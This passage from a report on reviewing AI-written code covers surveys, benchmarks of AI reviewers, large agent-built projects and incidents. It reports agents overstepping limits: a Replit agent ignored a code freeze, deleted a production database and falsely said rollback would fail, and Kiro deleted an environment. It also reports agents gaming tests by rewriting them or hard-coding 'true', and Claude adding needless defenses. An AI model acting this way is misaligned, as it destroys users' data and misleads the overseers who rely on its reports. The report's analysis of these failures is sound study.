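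The term "review" is just as vague. In LeadDev's survey with CodeRabbit, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit benefits if people believe human reviewers can't cope, but respondents had little reason to understate their understanding, so the true level may be lower than reported.

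An earlier LeadDev survey shows how easily a requirement to review code can be mistaken for actual review. *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), from Harness, a software vendor that took part in the survey, says that 57% of 500 engineering leaders use human review for every line of AI-generated code. LeadDev describes the same 57% as organizations that require such review. Leaders are likely to know what the rule is, but less likely to know whether a reviewer only skimmed a long diff.

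People's sense of time is unreliable too. In the CodeRabbit survey, 38% said review cycles had slowed since they adopted AI and 25% said they had sped up. Chen and Stratton's records also show a slowdown, but developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their own speed. Impressions of size may be just as unreliable. Two thirds of LeadDev's respondents said pull requests had grown, whereas Chen and Stratton found little change in average size. Companies differ, but people may also remember the few enormous pull requests best.

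DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, offers a reason why experiences vary so much. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI amplifies the strengths of good organizations and the problems of struggling ones. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, adds that AI increased the amount of work teams delivered but often made delivery less stable. A team with good tests might therefore benefit from the same agents that overwhelm a team without them. DORA's 2026 report calls the extra work of checking AI-generated code a "verification tax", according to *DORA 2026* by Kodus, which sells a code review tool.

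Few companies collect the figures they would need to tell whether their reviews work. In LeadDev's survey, only 22% of respondents said their organizations track defects that reach production, while 30% said their organizations track their use of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for.

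## Evaluations of AI reviewers and other aids to review

Few companies track whether their reviews catch faults, so most of the evidence on how to reduce the work of checking agent-written code comes from practitioners, benchmarks and the makers of review tools. Some aids reduce how much the reviewer has to read, and others use a model to do part of the reading.

### Approving a plan

Jules, Google's cloud coding agent, writes a plan for every task and waits for the user to approve it before writing code, according to *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026). Osmani also describes a demonstration in which the lead agent in a team rejected another agent's plan for a favorites feature because it left out a change to the database.

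Plan approval can save time even if reviewers rarely find a problem. Suppose a plan takes 5 minutes to read, and catching a wrong approach at that stage spares the reviewer from reading 1,000 lines, which takes 150 minutes in the worked example of fan-out. Reading plans then saves time if more than one in 30 is wrong. Osmani gives no measurements, but Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently find things to change.

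Reading an agent's plan probably does little to prevent one common kind of failure, breaking something that the request did not involve, because a plan would seldom mention it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had a model sort the failures of ten coding agents by cause, and this was the most common cause for nine of them.

### Splitting work into small, dependent pull requests

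Developers can split a large change into a series of PRs, each building on the one before, so that the reviewer only has to understand one small diff at a time. The first PR might add a column to a database, the second might add the code that fills it, and the third might add the page that displays it. Large changes were hard to review long before coding agents. Engineering Enablement cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which the size of a change was among the top three difficulties in code review.

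Smaller changes may help AI reviewers too. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's AI reviewer finds an average of 7.5 issues in PRs of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per thousand lines in large PRs and more than 10 per thousand in small ones. The reviewer may miss more in large changes, but large changes may also contain more lines that are hard to get wrong.

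In a series of PRs, however, a mistake in one can spoil the later ones. Cuadron and Gupta measured this with 280 sequences of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of real Python projects. Each agent built on its own earlier work, and hidden tests checked that work after every request, but the agent did not see the results. The requests were small (the developers' own versions changed a median of 73 lines), but only 51% of the sequences ended with code that passed all the tests. After an undetected mistake, agents failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started the same request from the developers' correct code.

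Small changes therefore help most when someone checks each one before the agent starts the next. Even a crude check helped. Agents that were told only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work, completed 59% of the sequences. But stopping for a check after every small PR shortens the run, so one person can keep fewer agents busy. The reviewer can instead let the agent finish the series and then review the PRs in order, but a fault near the start may then mean redoing the rest.

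### Attaching evidence to a change

An agent can submit test results, a screenshot or a recording of the new feature with its diff. Codex cites its terminal logs and test output for each task, so a reviewer can see what it ran. In Claude Code, Osmani uses hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) to send an agent back to work if the tests fail when it tries to finish. The reviewer then doesn't have to find those failures by hand.

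A reviewer can check a screenshot in seconds, but it shows the program in only one state. A screenshot of a favorites page with three items doesn't show what happens when the page is empty or when two people edit it at once.

Tests can cover many more cases, but an agent that has misunderstood a request may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance that work the agents reported as finished was wrong. They also had four models write tests from the specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the test suites accepted the developers' correct code.

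Tests written by someone else are stronger evidence, as is a demonstration of cases the reviewer chose. Specific feedback also reduces the rounds of repair needed. For two models in the same study, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as rejecting the work three times without giving a reason.

### Sorting changes by risk

In his essay on agentic code review, Osmani bases the amount of review on how much harm a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. Someone building a prototype alone can rely on tests, while a team that handles customers' money has more reason to read the code. He also uses agents to sort incoming PRs on his open-source projects.

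Large companies can automate the sorting of changes by risk, as Meta does with RADAR. In the RADAR paper's hypothetical example, a person who read only the riskiest tenth of changes would see 60% of those that cause incidents, six times as many as in a random tenth, but the other 40% would go unread.

Adams and colleagues also keep RADAR from merging the refactoring agent's work when the name of the agent's instruction set contains certain words, such as "test", so that test infrastructure doesn't change without human oversight.

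The size of a code change alone is a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication in a running service. The company's AI reviewer caught it, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it.

### How AI reviewers work, and what their makers report

GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, has done over 60 million reviews, according to figures Osmani cites. Simple AI reviewers read only the diff. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer trained by OpenAI for Codex that can also search the whole project and run code. In OpenAI's tests, these abilities helped a model find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

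OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth posting if the expected time it saves exceeds the time spent checking it plus the expected time lost to a false alarm. If a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false one wastes another 10, a comment is worth posting when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that saves one minute is never worth posting, because checking it takes longer than the time it saves.

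Anthropic's reviewer uses several agents at once, each looking for a different kind of fault. Another step checks their findings against how the code behaves, according to Anthropic's documentation. At launch in March 2026, a review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers doubted this would be practical for teams with many pull requests.

Anthropic says the share of its own pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool, and that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it, and neither figure measures how many faults the reviewer missed.

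### How many faults AI reviewers find

Independent benchmarks measure what AI reviewers miss. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 known defects in open-source projects back to the PRs that introduced them, then ran nine AI review systems on those PRs. The best systems found about a third of the defects, and nearly half of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it only by how useful its comments were would overestimate how many defects it catches.

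Finding a third of these defects is a better result than it sounds, because each had already passed whatever review its project did. The best systems ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Stronger models are now available, so current AI reviewers may do better.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) instead tested whether models find the issues that human reviewers raised. Across 350 PRs, eight models found 15% to 31% of those issues. AI reviewers therefore seem to catch some faults that people miss but overlook most of what people notice, which is a good reason to use both.

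The models Kumar tested did worse when they received more of the surrounding code, whereas OpenAI's reviewer did better with access to the whole project. This is probably because OpenAI's reviewer could choose what to look up, while Kumar gave each model a fixed set of material. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that AI reviewers also miss many defects when the evidence emerges over several rounds of review.

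Cuadron and Gupta ran a harder test with much newer models. Each of ten models judged 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong, and could write and run tests before deciding. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling correct work from wrong work, but it accepted 77% of the wrong pieces and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong pieces, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones, so its verdicts were only slightly better than chance.

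These were difficult cases, since each piece of wrong work came from an agent that considered it finished. Some of the verdicts may be unfair, because the specifications were written by models and had not yet been reviewed by a person. Still, the results suggest that an AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence that code is right, even if its individual comments are useful. This may be one reason the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey got so little relief from AI review.

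### Which comments authors act on

It is easier to measure how often authors act on a reviewer's comments than how many faults the reviewer misses, but the results vary widely. The figures below come from Trębacz and colleagues; an earlier analysis cited in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026); a security reviewer described in *iCodeReviewer* (2025); and a deployment at the appliance maker Beko.

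| Comments | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, on human-written PRs | Author changed the code | 53% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, on Codex-written PRs | Author changed the code | 46% |
| AI reviewers on GitHub | Author addressed the comment | 0.9–19.2% |
| Human reviewers in the same analysis | Author addressed the comment | 60% |
| iCodeReviewer, one production line | Comment accepted | 84% (C/C++), 71% (Java) |
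| AI reviewer at Beko | Comment marked as resolved | 73.8% |

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026), which cites the Beko figure, warns that closing a discussion doesn't prove that anyone fixed the fault. An author can mark a comment as resolved after deciding to ignore it, and may leave a correct comment alone because the problem is too small to matter.

How often developers act on AI review comments depends partly on how the comments are written. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers acted more often on concise, specific comments and left many vague ones unaddressed. iCodeReviewer looks only for security faults, which may help make its comments specific, but its acceptance rate was still low on a second production line.

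Chowdhury and colleagues also found that, among agent-written PRs from mid-2025, projects merged 45% of those with comments only from automated reviewers and 68% of those with comments only from people. The researchers attribute the difference to noisy comments, but they identified noise by searching for keywords, so a useful comment without those keywords counted as noise. A simpler explanation is that maintainers comment on the changes they want and leave the others to automated reviewers.

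### When the same model writes and reviews

Suppose a change contains 100 faults and each of two reviewers misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses 20% of the 20 faults that got past the first, so 4 get through. If the second misses half of those 20, 10 get through. If both miss the same 20, the second review catches no additional faults.

Reviewers with no connection to each other can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 5% of 75 easy faults and 65% of 25 hard ones. Each misses 20 faults in total, and about 11 get past both, nearly three times the 4 predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates of 20%.

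Using one model to both write and review code probably increases the overlap between the mistakes it makes and those it misses, since a model that misreads a request while writing may misread it again while reviewing. OpenAI uses the same underlying model for both. Trębacz and colleagues compare how often authors act on the reviewer's comments about Codex's code and about human code, and consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But this comparison can't reveal faults that the model overlooks in both roles.

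Cuadron and Gupta found that three GPT models were stricter with other models' code than with their own, but no better at telling correct code from wrong code. The models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct code and 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. The lower acceptance of other models' wrong code is therefore not a strong case for using a different model as the reviewer.

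In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that a second review caught more errors when a different model did it. The experiment used 30 programs and documents written by Claude, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. The mixed pair therefore missed 43%, more than the 36% expected if the two models' misses had been independent.

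Song's result doesn't prove that the improvement came from using different models. A single review by GPT-5.4 found as many errors as two reviews by Claude, and two by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. The experiment was also small, and only ten of the 30 items were code.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pairing of two models on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could rewrite the program but couldn't run it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

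| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own programs when it reviewed them, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. But when it reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired only three and broke 13 that had worked. This fits Cuadron and Gupta's test, in which the GPT models judged other models' correct code harshly. No pairing beat Claude working alone, which cost about half as much as having Claude review Codex's programs. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code.

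Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same work. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, all ten agents failed the same 45 or so of the 280 sequences (16%) on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A check that uses other information, such as a test from someone who knows what the customer needs, is more likely to catch what two models both miss.

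### Replacing reading with proof

For some code, a mathematical proof or an exhaustive test can replace reading. In Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, the programmer states what the code must do, and a checker verifies that the code does it for every possible input. The checker follows fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Vaughan (2026) describes AxDafny, a system that writes code and proofs together and uses the checker's error messages to repair them. It succeeded on 92.7% of the problems in DafnyBench. But Vaughan says Dafny isn't a practical choice for most people who use Codex.

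Exhaustive testing is simpler but works only for code with few possible inputs. A function that takes two one-byte numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. With two 64-bit numbers, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The tester also needs to know the right answer for each input. If an agent is rewriting an existing function, the old version can supply the answers, although the new one will then inherit any mistakes in them.

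Neither method can show that the specification is right or complete, so a program can pass even if it is far too slow or writes passwords to a log. In *The Verification Horizon*, Vaughan (2026) discusses a paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team argues that checking whether code matches the user's actual intent has become harder than producing the code.

Someone therefore still has to read the specification. Reading it instead of the code saves a lot of time for a sorting program, because one sentence can define the correct result. It saves much less for an app like MenuGen, where the rules may take as long to read as the code. The bad assumption about email addresses could also have gone into MenuGen's specification.

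## Project reports: software built with little human reading of the code

Evaluations of AI reviewers mostly test them on one change at a time, but since mid-2025 a few teams have built large programs while reading little or none of the code. Their reports describe the checks they used instead.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* and Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describe experiments at Anthropic and the code editor company Cursor, respectively. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the security software company StrongDM that set out to write no code by hand, and *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI with the same goal. Anthropic has also reported on translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into another programming language, and on building Scion, the system that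 now stores the company's main code base. The costs below cover model use but not people's time.

| Project | Result | Time | People | Agents or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | 1 | 16 agents, just under $20,000 |
| Web browser (Cursor) | Over 1 million lines | About a week | 1 | About 2,000 agents at peak |
| Translation of Bun (Anthropic) | About 1 million lines | Under 2 weeks | 1 | About $165,000 |
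| Internal product (OpenAI) | About 1 million lines | 5 months | 3, later 7 | – |
| Access management (StrongDM) | One released tool has 32,200 lines | Nearly 7 months at the time of the report | 3 | Target of $1,000 per engineer per day |
| Scion (Anthropic) | Handles up to 30,000 merges a day | 5 months | 7 | – |

### Comparison with a trusted program

Carlini wanted a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel. He ran each of the 16 agents in a loop, so it started a new task as soon as it finished one, and he spent most of his effort on the tests. Existing test suites gave the agents hundreds of separate failures to work on. But building the kernel was one enormous task, so every agent hit the same bug and they overwrote each other's fixes.

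Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and recompiling some of them with GCC narrowed the search. If one file in 1,000 is at fault, halving the number of candidates each time finds it in about ten attempts. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files, and nobody had to read the compiler or know what correct machine code looks like.

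The finished compiler builds Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who worked on the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the published code and was generally impressed.

The comparison with GCC only tested whether compiled programs worked. Programs from the agents' compiler ran more slowly than those from GCC with all its optimizations switched off. One piece of code needed to start Linux on x86 processors must fit in 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced a version of more than 60, so GCC compiles that code instead. Carlini tried hard to remove several such limitations, but new features and fixes frequently broke functions that had worked. This fits Zechner's warning about accumulating errors, although Carlini attributes it to the limits of Claude Opus 4.6,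 which newer models have since surpassed.

The Bun project is stronger evidence, because people now depend on the result. Jarred Sumner, who co-founded Bun and works at Anthropic, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they could run against both versions. All of them passed before the merge, but 19 regressions (things that had stopped working) surfaced afterwards, according to Anthropic's *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*. Sumner has fixed them, and the Rust version has been part of Claude Code since June 2026.

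Sumner put his effort into a rulebook for the translation. He first tried it on three files and found two problems that would otherwise have spread across all 1,448 files. When reviewing agents keep finding the same mistake, Anthropic recommends adding a rule and regenerating the affected files instead of correcting each one. A person then judges the rule that produced many changes, much as reviewers do under Google's exemption for automated refactoring.

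Many programs lack a test suite as good as Bun's. Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, translated a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript and checked it by comparing the two versions' output in seven realistic scenarios, counting every difference as a bug. He ran the whole translation three times, improving the instructions each time, and threw away the first two results. Claude then wrote and ran more tests over four nights, which found small faults the seven scenarios had missed.

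Anthropic also recommends checking that the tests pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken copy. Tests that pass on the broken copy would probably pass on a bad translation too.

### Scenarios the agent cannot see

StrongDM's team, whose rules now forbid people to write or review code, had no existing program to copy. The team soon found that agents took shortcuts when they could see the tests. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returns "true" or by rewriting the test to match faulty code.

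The team therefore wrote what it calls scenarios, each describing something a user wants to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code base. McCarthy compares them to the examples that researchers hold back when they train a model, so the model can't memorize the answers. An agent that never sees a scenario has to write code that works more generally to pass it. This protection weakens if people paste each failure back into the agent's instructions, because the agent gradually learns what the scenarios contain.

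A language model judges the results, and the team defines "satisfaction" as the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user. This average can hide a serious fault. If the team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and satisfaction is 95%, every scenario may fail occasionally, or one may fail every time. If the scenario that always fails tests whether a former employee's access is removed, the product is unsafe.

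StrongDM's product manages permissions across services that other companies run, and testing against the real services would have been slow and sometimes dangerous. The team had agents build imitations of six of these services, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. The team could then run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be too risky to cause on a live service.

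If an imitation and the product share the same misunderstanding of Okta, the scenarios will pass and the product will fail for customers. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, reports requiring them to work with the popular public software libraries that other programs use to connect to each service (relayed in Willison, 2026, *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*). This again compares the imitations with trusted code, but only for the behavior that those libraries depend on.

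Willison saw working demonstrations in October 2025, three months after the team formed. He was struck that anyone would build security software this way, and he doubted the economics. Three engineers spending $1,000 a day each would match the total cost of the C compiler in about seven working days.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that it is hard to trace a failure in StrongDM's code to someone responsible, because no person read the code, wrote the test it passed or built the imitation it ran against. A company can still accept liability for whatever it ships, but that doesn't give it anyone who can explain what went wrong.

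McCarthy's account shows that a small team could build an elaborate testing system. He gives no satisfaction scores, defect counts or comparison with reviewed code, so readers can't tell from his account how many faults reached customers.

### Rules on structure and cheap repairs

At OpenAI, people could review pull requests but didn't have to, and the team gradually passed almost all review to agents. Reading the product's million lines at 400 lines an hour would have taken 2,500 hours, or nearly all the working time of three engineers for five months.

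The team replaced part of that reading with automatic rules about how the code fits together. Each area of the product has a fixed series of layers, from basic data types up to the screens that users see, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. A program checks every change and rejects violations. Its error messages include instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent can usually continue without human help. Other rules cover names, file sizes and checks on incoming data.

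Such rules can stop a screen from bypassing the layers beneath it, but they can't verify that it shows the right balance. To check behavior, Codex starts a separate copy of the product for each change and operates it like a user. It can record a video of a bug, fix the bug and record a second video of the corrected version. People set priorities, turned users' feedback into requirements and checked results. Lopopolo says their capacity to test the product became the bottleneck as output grew.

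The rules also failed to prevent slop at first, because agents copied existing patterns, including poor ones. The engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning it up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents regularly look for violations and propose corrections. A person could review most of these corrections in under a minute. *Harness engineering* gives no figures on whether the code became easier to change.

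The team let most changes merge with few conditions, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code. But the harm a failure could do seems a better guide to how freely to merge than the amount of code. The product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and a few outside testers, who could put up with a broken feature until an agent fixed it. A quick fix would help much less if a failure had leaked someone's private data.

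Cursor accepted faults for a similar reason. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explains that requiring every commit to compile would have forced thousands of agents to wait for each other. Small errors got in as a result, but agents fixed them within a few more commits, and Lin says the error rate stayed steady. This is some evidence that errors don't have to accumulate, but his examples are broken syntax and mismatched interfaces between components, which a compiler reports at once. A wrong assumption produces no compiler error, so it can stay in the code until someone notices it.

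Planning agents divided the work on the browser into tasks, and working agents carried them out. An earlier arrangement without planners had failed, partly because agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes instead. Once a run had started, Lin could stop it but not steer it. The agents had copies of the official web standards, the Rust compiler's error messages and reference images to compare with screenshots of their own pages.

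With these checks, the agents got the browser to display Wikipedia and CNN usably, though slowly. The checks did not catch decisions that Lin had never ruled out. The agents adopted an outside library for arranging pages, although he had meant to build the browser from scratch, and one agent switched off JavaScript because others hadn't finished that part. Lin blames his instructions for the unwanted libraries.

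Lin never intended the browser for real use. Cursor was more careful with its own editor, where agents spent over three weeks replacing the library behind the interface, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The change passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it "still needs careful review".

### A new source-control system at Anthropic

Source control stores every version of a company's code, so a serious fault in it could stop all the company's programmers from working. Anthropic's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) explains that Git could no longer keep up with the company's agents. Anthropic merged an average of 2,500 changes a day in May and reported over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be a peak. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 changes a day early that month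 and 30,401 on September 9. Spending two minutes on each of 30,000 changes would take 1,000 hours a day.

Seven people built Scion, along with a new code review tool and several related systems, and moved Anthropic onto them in five months. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, compares this with a similar move at Google that took a larger team over four years, though under harder conditions. Anthropic says Scion needs 1/200 of the computing capacity of the Git servers it replaced and retrieves code in seconds instead of minutes.

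Scion's builders left some of the most dangerous work to proven software. Newman points out that the data is stored in professionally managed services, including Google's Spanner database. The basic design had also been tried before. In *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke*, the programmer who blogs as sunshowers (2026) argues that Scion's whole way of organizing data follows Mononoke, the system Meta uses. In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer, who works on source control at the data company Databricks, also regards Scion's way of recording changes as copied from Mononoke. Anthropic updated its account two days after publication to say more about earlier projects. Scion is therefore good evidence that agents can build a known design quickly, but weaker evidence that they can devise one.

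People were also more involved in Scion than in Cursor's browser. Agents searched one another's work for flaws, which Anthropic found effective but "myopic". Skilled engineers had to stop Claude from adding complicated defenses against hypothetical problems, and an engineer needs to understand the system to tell which problems are hypothetical.

The Claude Code team tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverted changes or incidents, according to Osmani, Lunt and Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

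Reverts and incidents are worth counting, but they only reflect faults that someone has noticed. Neither count includes undiscovered security holes or a gradual loss of understanding of the code, so a team could cut review time for months before either count rose.

### When close reading adds little

Bun is the strongest example against close reading. Reading its million new lines would have taken about 2,500 hours, as it would for OpenAI's. If the readers had caught 70% of the faults, like the careful reader in the worked example of fan-out, they would have found about 13 of the 19 regressions, or one for roughly every 190 hours of reading. That would be worthwhile only if fixing a regression after release were very expensive. Readers might also have found faults that no user has reported yet, so this calculation may understate the benefit of reading, but a great many extra tests could be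 written in 2,500 hours.

This works because the old program's behavior determines most of what the new one should do, including rules that nobody wrote down, provided that some test exercises them. It provides no guidance for features the old program never had.

People can also skip reading the code when nothing depends on it yet. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the finance software company Ramp, looked for a large piece of code that Claude Fable could write and he wouldn't read. He chose part of the company's testing system, not its product. According to Anthropic's *Q&A*, Ramp ran the code "in shadow" for a few weeks, which usually means running it beside the existing system without acting on its results. The company could then compare the two on a lot of real data before relying on the new code.

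Security is harder to check from a program's behavior alone. Scenarios describe what users are likely to do, and attackers look for cases the scenarios left out. Comparing a new program with an old one can also miss vulnerabilities, because the two can agree on every ordinary input and both be open to attack. Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to test their defenses, calls it "a real concern" that programmers might deploy software they have never personally verified.

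Automatic rules can at least help people choose which code to read. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors except in blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4% of Bun's new code. A security reviewer could start with those blocks, although many vulnerabilities, such as a missing permission check, have nothing to do with memory. Anthropic uses other safeguards besides tests. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes a compulsory code review before changes go further, and remote machines that limit the damage a compromised agent can do.

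If nobody has written down the requirements, a person has to supply them at some point. *Harness Engineering*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website that discusses OpenAI's project, argues that good automatic checks should direct human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it. For Lin's browser, that would have meant reading the short list of outside libraries, where the unwanted one was easy to see, and leaving most of the million lines unread.

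### Which projects get reported, and what happens to the code later

Five of the six projects come from companies that sell models or coding agents. These companies know their tools unusually well and benefit when other companies use them more. Outsiders can examine the compiler and the browser because the builders published the code. For OpenAI's product and Scion, readers have to rely mostly on the builders' own accounts.

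The reports include failures, such as Cursor's first attempts at coordination and Krieger's two discarded translations, but most of these were steps toward something that worked. A company that abandons an agent-built product after six months has little reason to write about it. The reports also describe only some of the successes in detail. Anthropic, for example, says its developers translated ten code packages in a month and describes two of them in detail. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these accounts without knowing how many projects teams started.

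The reports also cover short periods. StrongDM's team had worked this way the longest, for just under seven months when it published its account. Naur's compiler example suggests that serious damage to a design shows up when other people try to extend the program, which may be years later. Lopopolo acknowledges that OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the structure of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years.

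The C compiler became hard to change within two weeks, which is early and discouraging evidence about one model, Opus 4.6. Stronger models may be able to maintain code that it could not. After the first browser experiments, Willison predicted that a small team using AI would build a production-grade browser by 2029. A useful test would be to add the same features to two similar programs a year after release, one that people had read closely and one that they hadn't, and compare the time taken and the number of new faults.

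## Incidents and the rules that followed

Companies publish reports on their own projects, but incidents become public when someone loses data and complains, or when a journalist obtains internal documents. A well-documented incident can show how a failure happened and which check was missing, but not how often such failures happen or whether a person working without AI would have made the same mistake.

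### Deleted databases and files

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, but the agent deleted the production database. SFist (2025) reports that it also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data himself.

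Lemkin had asked for a human check, but only in words, and the agent still had access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying this would prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit also improved its rollback tools and worked on a planning-only mode. The separation protects users even if the model ignores an instruction and nobody is watching, whereas a planning mode helps only those who turn it on.

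When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of its actions even if it is false.

A similar loss happened a year later with a much stronger model. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5, which had unrestricted permissions from the developer, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. The agent's message, quoted in the Russian headline, was "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." This was more honest than the Replit agent's wrong advice about recovery.

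Such mistakes can take seconds. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane blamed Cursor and Claude Opus, while many people online blamed Crane. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes another alleged case, in which Claude Code wiped out 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so a program that carelessly clears the junction can delete the other folder's files.

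A developer who checks each agent every ten minutes can't stop a mistake that takes nine seconds. An approval prompt would appear in time, but most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command they were shown. Restricted permissions, and backups that the agent can't reach, don't depend on anyone's attention. Reading the diff afterwards wouldn't have prevented the damage in any of these cases, because it happened during the run.

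### Kiro and the December outage at Amazon

Large companies have more safeguards than a lone developer, but an agent can still inherit too much access from the engineer who runs it. In December 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

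According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

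Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

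The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible, since Kiro chose a repair that involved deleting the environment and the permissions allowed it to do so. Amazon is right that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand, but that leaves open how likely an engineer would have been to choose such a drastic repair. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect an AI product.

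Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access. The rule is sensible whichever account is correct, since a second person might notice that a role is too powerful or that a plan is too destructive.

### The retail outages of March 2026

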